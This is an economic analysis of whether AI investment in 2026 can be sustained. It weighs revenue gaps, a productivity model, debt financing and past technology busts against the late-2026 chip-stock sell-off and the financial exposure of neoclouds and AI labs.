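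OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $118 billion is between a third and a half of that. But the two labs use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so the comparison is unfair to them. Most of the missing revenue has to come from other customers and from the large companies' own products.

Even if spending stopped growing, the companies would need much more revenue. If they kept investing $605 billion a year in AI and their chips lasted six years, their stock of equipment would keep growing until replacements took up the whole budget. By then they would need about $950 billion a year in revenue, four times what they would need at the end of 2026.

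Cahn's "$600 billion question" is an earlier version of this calculation. In 2024 he took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of about $150 billion and doubled them to include the other costs of data centers, such as buildings and energy. He doubled the result again because the companies that use the chips need a gross margin of about 50%. By this calculation, AI needed to bring in $600 billion in revenue, far more than it was earning.

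Cahn's rule requires $200 of revenue for every $100 of data center costs. The worked example requires about $158 over six years, mostly because it covers only the data center's owner and includes no profit for the lab that rents it. Cahn's figure is best understood as the revenue that one year's purchases must bring in over their whole life, which equals the revenue needed each year only when spending is level. While spending is growing quickly, most of the equipment is new and has years left to earn revenue, so a large shortfall in one year doesn't prove that the investment will fail.

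By 2025, Cahn thought his question seemed "quaint" next to the plans companies were announcing. He put OpenAI's annualized revenue at over $12 billion and Anthropic's at over $5 billion. He was right about the size of the gap, but OpenAI's revenue has since grown roughly fourfold and Anthropic's roughly 13-fold, so the labs have closed some of it faster than his essay suggested.

Lee and Greenbaum's baseline is larger still. It starts at $765 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, rises to $1.6 trillion in 2031 and adds up to about $7.6 trillion over the six years. They took Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of what companies spend on AI computing, and worked out how many data centers and how much power the chips would need. The $7.6 trillion total is therefore based on analysts' chip forecasts and isn't evidence that customers will want that much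 AI.

If chips last six years and costs match the worked example, $7.6 trillion of equipment would require about $2 trillion of revenue in 2031, or 1.8% of today's world output. Shorter-lived chips would also raise the $7.6 trillion, because companies would have to replace more of them before 2031. Lee and Greenbaum also describe how a stall might begin without any bad news about AI. If shortages of power or labor delayed enough projects at once, investors might doubt that revenue would arrive in time, and companies might postpone or shrink their plans.

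### What companies must believe about AI

Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter assume that the companies are investing sensibly and work out how productive AI must be for that to be true.

In the model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar spent earns only the required return, assumed to be 15%. If AI becomes more productive, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in the same proportion. The growth in equipment therefore indicates how much managers think AI's productivity has risen. The required return is the same before and after that rise, so it cancels out of the calculation.

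They assume that AI equipment lasts four years, so a quarter of it wears out each year. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace what wore out, they owned $620 billion of equipment. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest about $2,452 billion. The estimate is then:

productivity increase = (2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

A 2.7-fold increase raises the ideal stock from $620 billion to about $1,670 billion. In the model, companies can make the whole adjustment in the first year, when they replace $155 billion of old equipment and add about $1,050 billion. Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years costs another $1,250 billion, which accounts for the rest of the spending.

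The increase applies only to the AI sector, which was about 3% of the economy before the boom, so it raises total output by about 5% by 2030. The paper then allows for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in each of two years. That probability is meant to represent the greatest possible uncertainty and is not a forecast.

| Further jumps in AI productivity | Assumed chance | Total gain in output by 2030 | AI sector's share of output | AI investment a year afterwards |
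|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

The paper estimates that the five companies will invest $1,090 billion in 2027, so the $441 billion in the first row would be a cut of about 60%. Spending falls in this case because the companies have finished building and only have to replace what wears out, even though AI has made the economy 5% larger. The paper assumes that financing is always available, so a funding gap does not cause the fall. Investment can therefore fall steeply even if AI is as productive as managers now believe, provided it stops improving.

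The estimate of 2.7 depends partly on spending in 2027, for which none of the companies had given formal guidance. If they spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the estimate would fall to 2.4. It would rise if part of the $155 billion in 2022 was unrelated to AI, because the AI stock would then have started smaller.

A bigger concern is that managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds enough to serve customers that only one of them can win. To test the race explanation, they repeated the calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor. The required increase still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race alone doesn't explain the spending. But all these figures reflect what companies seem to believe, so they would be the same just before a bust.

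The paper provides another check on the revenue needed. In its model, the AI sector's yearly output rises from $870 billion before the boom to about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2027. A third of output pays for equipment, so the equipment's share of the increase is about $490 billion a year. The formula in the previous section gives about $600 billion for the same date, also assuming that chips last four years. These two quite different methods suggest that AI equipment must soon earn around half a trillion dollars a year more than before the boom.

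### Who is filling the gap

Until that revenue arrives, lenders and shareholders are supplying much of the money.

| Money raised in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Bonds from hyperscalers (expected for the year) | over $305 billion |
| Alphabet's share sale | $80 billion |
| SpaceX's stock market listing | $75 billion |
| Anthropic's funding round in May | $65 billion |
| Anthropic's stock market listing | over $100 billion |

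The bond figure, a Bank of England estimate reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), is more than double the 2025 amount. Alphabet announced its share sale in June, according to the Associated Press' *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026). The sale equals about two-fifths of Alphabet's planned investment for 2026. Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March alone, about a quarter of its planned investment. The total for Anthropic's listing comes from Dina and is higher than the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised at first.

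Together these sources provided about $625 billion, equal to about three-quarters of the $828 billion that the five companies planned to invest. The share they actually financed is smaller, because some of the bonds may replace older debt, SpaceX may spend part of its money on rockets, and Anthropic has yet to spend much of what it raised.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Loans, leases and guarantees tie companies together, so trouble at one is more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that the five hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, almost five times their planned investment for 2026. Off-balance-sheet commitments, such as promises to rent a data center or cover another company's debt, don't appear as borrowing in the accounts, which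 makes it hard to judge whether a company could meet them in a crisis.

The Bank said that these commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. This is similar to the funding-gap argument, but the Bank was warning about a risk to the financial system, not predicting a fall in AI investment. It also expected AI companies to need more financing in 2027, and thought their borrowing might be raising interest rates around the world, which would make new data centers more expensive to finance.

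### Which view the figures favor

AI revenue is growing faster than investment, which suggests smooth gains are more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic together had more than five times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, while the four large companies roughly doubled their yearly investment. Anthropic nearly broke even while growing this fast. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that customers still wanted more computing than the company could supply, and that it had invested less than planned because some deliveries were late.

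The dollar amounts support the funding-gap view. The two labs' annualized revenue rose by about $90 billion over the year, while the four companies' yearly investment rose by up to $380 billion. Most of the largest companies no longer cover their investment with their own cash. OpenAI is using more cash than it expected, and its sales have stopped growing. It struggled to raise $20 billion in the autumn when Anthropic raised over $100 billion. Investors seem to be choosing between labs, which is a milder problem than a general loss of confidence. But OpenAI's trouble could spread, because it is a large customer of companies that have borrowed to build for it.

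Whether AI revenue catches up with spending depends largely on how quickly Anthropic's growth slows. If the five companies in the Wachters' paper invest as much as the paper estimates for 2027, their AI equipment will need to bring in about $490 billion a year by the end of that year to pay for itself, even if the chips last six years. If Anthropic kept growing at its third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, its annualized revenue alone would reach about $570 billion by then. At 20% a quarter, it would reach about $190 billion, and the rest of the industry would have to earn the other $300 billion.

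## Whether falling share prices lead to spending cuts

Anthropic and the rest of the industry have time to raise their revenue enough to cover their costs only if investors stay patient. Falling share prices are the most visible sign that investors are losing patience, but Todd argued that prices can crash without much effect on spending. Spending fell in some past busts but not in others.

| Episode | Share prices | Spending | Time to recover | Did the technology keep improving? |
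|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications, from 2000 | Nasdaq fell 78% | fell by half | about four years to stabilize | yes |
| AI research, 1970s | not relevant, because governments paid | funders ended whole programs | about a decade | slowly |
| AI industry, late 1980s | makers of specialized AI computers collapsed | their market mostly disappeared | most of a decade | yes |
| Large technology companies, 2022 | fell by 29% to 64% | rose 20%, then fell 7% | one year | yes, very quickly |

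### Telecommunications after 2000

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces the telecom boom, which began in 1997, to changes in technology and regulation that made the industry's future very hard to forecast. Companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic, which grew quickly but much more slowly than they had expected. The bust began in 2000.

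According to Noam (2006), the industry had run up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion of value. Capital investment halved, equipment makers collapsed and research shrank. The industry stabilized in 2004 but didn't return to its boom-year pace.

Technology spending as a whole fell less. US businesses spent almost 17% less on computers, communications equipment and software in 2001 than in 2000. Because prices were falling, the amount of equipment and software they bought fell by only 11%, and grew by 21% in 2003. Companies that had borrowed to build networks cut the most, while most other buyers paused for a year or two.

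Technical progress made the telecom bust worse. New equipment let each fiber carry many times as much traffic, so the cables already in the ground were enough for years. Better algorithms could likewise make existing AI chips sufficient if customers' demand for AI grows more slowly than efficiency.

Today's AI boom differs in three ways:

- **Funding.** Telecom companies relied on bonds and on loans from equipment makers. The hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, though they now borrow too. Companies that rent out AI chips look much more like the telecom companies.
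- **Asset life.** Fiber lasts for decades, so its owners could stop building for a long time. Chips last perhaps three to six years. A bust in AI would leave less behind, but companies would have to start buying again sooner.
- **Customers.** Many telecom companies sold capacity to internet start-ups and to one another, and these customers failed at the same time. AI suppliers also depend on a few labs, but Anthropic's revenue comes from a wide range of businesses.

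### The AI funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s

In the 1970s, AI researchers, whose work was funded mostly by governments, lost their funding without any fall in share prices. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the government to end most of its support. In the United States, the defense research agency DARPA funded speech-understanding systems for five years. One of them, Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, met the program's main target of recognizing about 1,000 words. DARPA still declined to fund a follow-up program in 1976, partly because Harpy worked only with very restricted sentences.

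Large public programs returned in both countries in 1983. By then businesses were also buying expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. Many of these ran on costly computers built for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Expert systems had also proved expensive to maintain. DARPA cut its AI funding around the same time.

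Research continued on smaller budgets. Neural networks and statistical speech recognition both advanced in the late 1980s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers benefited because spending by other customers had made computers cheaper. Such spending would help less now, because AI companies are among the main customers for the most advanced chips, and a cut in their orders would also slow the development of better ones.

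These episodes are a poor guide to the size of a future cut. A few agencies could end a program by not renewing it, and the sums were tiny by today's standards. Customers had also found AI wasn't very useful, whereas in 2026 businesses are paying AI labs more than $100 billion a year.

### What the hyperscalers did in 2022 and 2023

Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022 as interest rates rose and gamers bought fewer of its chips. Shares in its biggest customers fell too: Meta's by 64% over the year, Amazon's by 50%, Alphabet's by 39% and Microsoft's by 29%.

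| Capital spending ($ billion) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 61 | 64 | 53 |
| Alphabet | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| Microsoft (years to June) | 21 | 24 | 28 |
| Meta | 19 | 32 | 28 |
| Total | 126 | 151 | 141 |

Amazon and Meta, the two companies that cut spending in 2023, were also the two whose shares fell most, but falling share prices were probably not the main reason for the cuts. Amazon had built too many warehouses during the pandemic, and most of its cut was in warehouses and transport. Meta's advertising revenue had shrunk.

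Meta is the better example of pressure from shareholders. In October 2022 it said its capital spending could reach $39 billion in 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. By February it had lowered the maximum to $33 billion, and the shares jumped by more than a fifth. Meta said it had found a cheaper design for its data centers, but the market's reaction gave other chief executives a reason to consider cuts.

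Nvidia's shares set a new record in May 2023, and total spending rose back above its 2022 level in 2024. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains much of this recovery, which would probably have taken longer without it.

In 2022 the hyperscalers could pay for nearly all of this spending from their own cash, and AI was a small part of it. In 2026 AI makes up most of their spending, and four of the five biggest spenders no longer cover it with cash from operations. A fall in share prices therefore puts more pressure on AI budgets now than it did in 2022.

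### From the June peak to the October results

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, the main index of chip shares, set a record on June 22, 2026, and then fell 20.6% in July (Ehsan 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). It recovered part of the loss by the end of September.

Lenders were pulling back during that recovery. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September. Monthly figures are volatile, and one very large deal can distort them, but a fall of 80% suggests that credit was tightening well before shares had their worst weeks. The chip index did not show this tightening in September.

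At the start of 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion that year, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. Chip shares fell by a fifth in July, but by the time the companies reported their results in late October, all three had raised their plans by $10 billion to $20 billion.

On October 30 the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.9%, and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the drop partly to the companies' high spending and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. Investors were objecting to how much cash the companies were spending, as Meta's shareholders had in 2022, but this time the companies hadn't agreed to spend less.

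### The November sell-off

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on November 3. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its October 6 record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to voters' rejection of data centers.

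Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists several other worries. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, which made it harder for smaller companies to raise money. Investors were unsure whether AI would earn enough to justify its cost. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US data center capacity due to open in 2028.

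Amazon's shares fell 2.5% that day and Alphabet's and Microsoft's about 2% each, while CoreWeave's fell 12% and Nebius's 15%. CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, smaller companies that build data centers and rent out AI chips. Both had lost at least half their value since October 6. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record.

The chip index fell 25% between the end of September and the end of November. It had last fallen by more than 10% two months in a row in 2008. But as Ehsan notes, it was still 33% higher than at the start of the year, so the fall reversed only part of a large gain.

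Some of the share price movement had little to do with demand for AI. Nvidia's shares fell 25% in November, the month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and then returned. They jumped 31% when he was reinstated, according to a headline in *美股半导体股跌幅扩大* (2026), a report on the chip sell-off by the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Shares in Broadcom, which also sells AI chips, fell less than 1% over the month.

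Prices were still volatile in December. The index climbed back above 10,000 on December 3 and fell 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

### Whether any large company has cut its plans

Microsoft cut its forecast of capital spending for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). That is about 3% of the roughly $170 billion it expected to spend in 2026. Microsoft blamed neoclouds that were late delivering data centers, and it announced the change before the November sell-off, so falling share prices can't have been the reason.

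The other reductions reported by early December were in analysts' forecasts. None of the hyperscalers had announced a large cut in response to its share price. This is only partly reassuring because companies usually set next year's budgets around the turn of the year, so their January and February results will be a much better test than the five weeks after the election.

The largest change in a forecast came from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It cut its forecast of neoclouds' data center investment for 2027 to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and Amazon by 2%.

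Its analysts gave much the same reasons that Reuters had reported a month earlier. Until mid-2026, demand was accelerating, companies had secured electricity and customers in advance, and investors were eager to lend. Mandeep Singh, one of the analysts, said almost all of these conditions had since weakened (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*).

The new forecast averages $189 billion a year, so whether it still implies growth depends on how much neoclouds are spending now. If they invested $100 billion in 2026, the old forecast implied growth of about 52% a year and the new one implies about 27%. If they invested $200 billion, the new forecast implies a slight decline.

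Bloomberg Intelligence expects combined capital spending by neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by a high single-digit percentage in 2028. Spending would still rise in 2028, but growth of 8% after the doubling of 2026 would be an investment stall. If chips improve at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the amount of computing power purchased each year would still roughly double in 2027 and grow by about 60% in 2028.

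Other forecasters disagree about the size of the slowdown:

- The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast in October. It expects nine large American and Chinese companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, which is 60% more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had previously expected growth of 50%.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast in November. It now expects companies to spend $923 billion on AI chips in 2030, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Even this is more than the five biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026 in chips, buildings and everything else combined.
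- The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said that growth in the hyperscalers' AI spending may have peaked, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

TrendForce published its forecast before the election, so the later forecasts probably deserve more weight. SemiAnalysis's reasons were that the leading labs were adding new revenue more slowly, financing had tightened, and 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers were delayed. The slowdown in new revenue is particularly relevant to the funding gap.

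In mid-November, companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years (Thoelcke 2026, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*), so a shortage of customers wasn't yet the main problem. The reports of unsold servers in early December may be a sign that this is changing.

### Why rapid progress did not prevent the sell-off

These shares fell in autumn 2026 even though AI was improving unusually fast, at least by METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. Capability gains alone were apparently not enough to keep investors happy.

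A better model doesn't lower interest rates, speed up a building permit, overcome a town's opposition to a data center or make clear which company will keep the profits. Share prices had also risen so far by June that investors must have been expecting rapid progress, so AI had to exceed their expectations to push prices higher.

AI progress may be necessary for continued investment, but it was not enough to support share prices in 2026. That is a problem for the view that steady progress will sustain investment.

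However, investors still put money into AI when progress came with revenue from customers. Investors reportedly asked for about six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering in its November listing, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻's *美股半导体板块盘中普遍下跌，费城半导体指数跌4.29%* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the company was worth about $1.06 trillion, even after its shares had dropped 8.5% in a day.

### Neoclouds and labs are the most exposed

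Neoclouds have to buy chips and build data centers before they can collect any rent, and they mostly borrow the money to do it. Gibson (2026) reports in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* that their revenue is growing at a record pace, but they spend far more cash than they generate.

A neocloud that buys chips mostly with debt can have little money left after paying its lenders. Suppose it buys $10 billion of chips with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans, which it repays over four years. It collects $3.5 billion a year in rent and spends $0.5 billion on electricity and staff, which leaves $3 billion a year to pay its lenders. Repaying the principal takes an average of $2 billion of that, before interest.

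| First year | Left for lenders ($ billion) | Owed to lenders ($ billion) | Cash left over ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans cost 9% | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.28 |
| Loans cost 12% | 3.00 | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| Loans cost 9%, rents fall 10% | 2.65 | 2.72 | −0.07 |
| Loans cost 12%, rents fall 10% | 2.65 | 2.96 | −0.31 |

A hyperscaler that had paid cash for the same chips would still have $2.65 billion left after the fall in rents, but the neocloud would miss a payment unless it could find more money.

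Long contracts protect neoclouds from falling rents only if their customers can pay. Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026, according to Gibson. Both neoclouds' futures therefore depend on Anthropic's growth. If the neoclouds run out of money first, Anthropic will have to find the computing power elsewhere. The late deliveries to Microsoft show that trouble at a neocloud can reduce a much richer company's spending.

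Nvidia is exposed as well, because it sells chips to neoclouds and has invested in some of them, including $2 billion in CoreWeave in early 2026. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* casts doubt on how many of these companies the market can support. Equipment makers such as Lucent were hurt in a similar way after 2000, when telecom companies they had lent to went bankrupt.

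The neoclouds can still raise some money. On December 7, the day their shares fell on Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast, CoreWeave announced that the trading firm Jane Street would invest another $3 billion in the company.

AI labs that depend on new funding rounds face a different risk, which is that new investors may refuse to buy at any reasonable price because they doubt that anyone will fund the next round. A lower valuation alone does little damage. A lab valued at $800 billion that needs $40 billion has to sell a stake of about 5%. If its valuation halves, it has to sell about 9%, which existing shareholders would dislike but could accept.

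OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that might have to cut spending if share prices fell, because it still uses more cash than it brings in, while Anthropic has large reserves. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams don't have to sell shares to outsiders, so a crash would affect them only if their parent companies chose to cut their budgets.

### Forecasts and bets on a crash

Some people have put numbers on the risk, but they define a crash differently.

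In an online discussion in early 2025, one forecaster gave a 70% chance of a crash by August 2029. To count as a crash, a large reduction in AI investment and a corresponding crash in AI companies' shares must each last at least three months, but the forecaster did not say how large the reduction must be. Since August 2024, the estimate had risen from over 80% to over 90%, fallen to 40% and then risen again in steps. The reasons included the labs' losses, competition from cheap Chinese models, Microsoft's canceled data center deals and the technology industry's growing influence on the US government.

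A 70% chance over four and a half years is about 24% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Investment had not fallen by December 2026. If the yearly risk has stayed the same, the chance of a crash by August 2029 is now about 50%. The forecaster also pointed out that investment might fall from a much higher level than in 2024. If spending fell by a third from its 2026 level, it would still be well above its 2025 level.

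The same person gave a 40% chance of a crash within 2025, using a looser definition. It required a broad reduction in investment in AI companies, customers' spending on them, or both, so a fall in share prices alone would not count. No such crash happened, and the hyperscalers' capital spending rose by more than 60% that year.

The forecaster also offered to bet on a crash at odds of 1 to 7. A bet at those odds breaks even if the chance of a crash is 12.5%, so a critic pointed out that they were very generous to someone who thought the chance was 40%. Another reader proposed canceling the bet if the whole stock market crashed too, so that it would test whether AI's own finances had caused the crash. The forecaster preferred to count any crash, because AI companies would be weaker either way.

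In 2024, Todd used option prices to estimate a 15% chance that Nvidia's shares would lose more than half their value within a year. This is the narrowest definition, since it covers only the share price and not spending.

The 2026 sell-off arguably meets the share-price condition of the 70% forecast. Chip shares have been below their June record for more than five months, and were 35% below it at the end of November. The forecast also called for a large reduction in investment, which has not happened.
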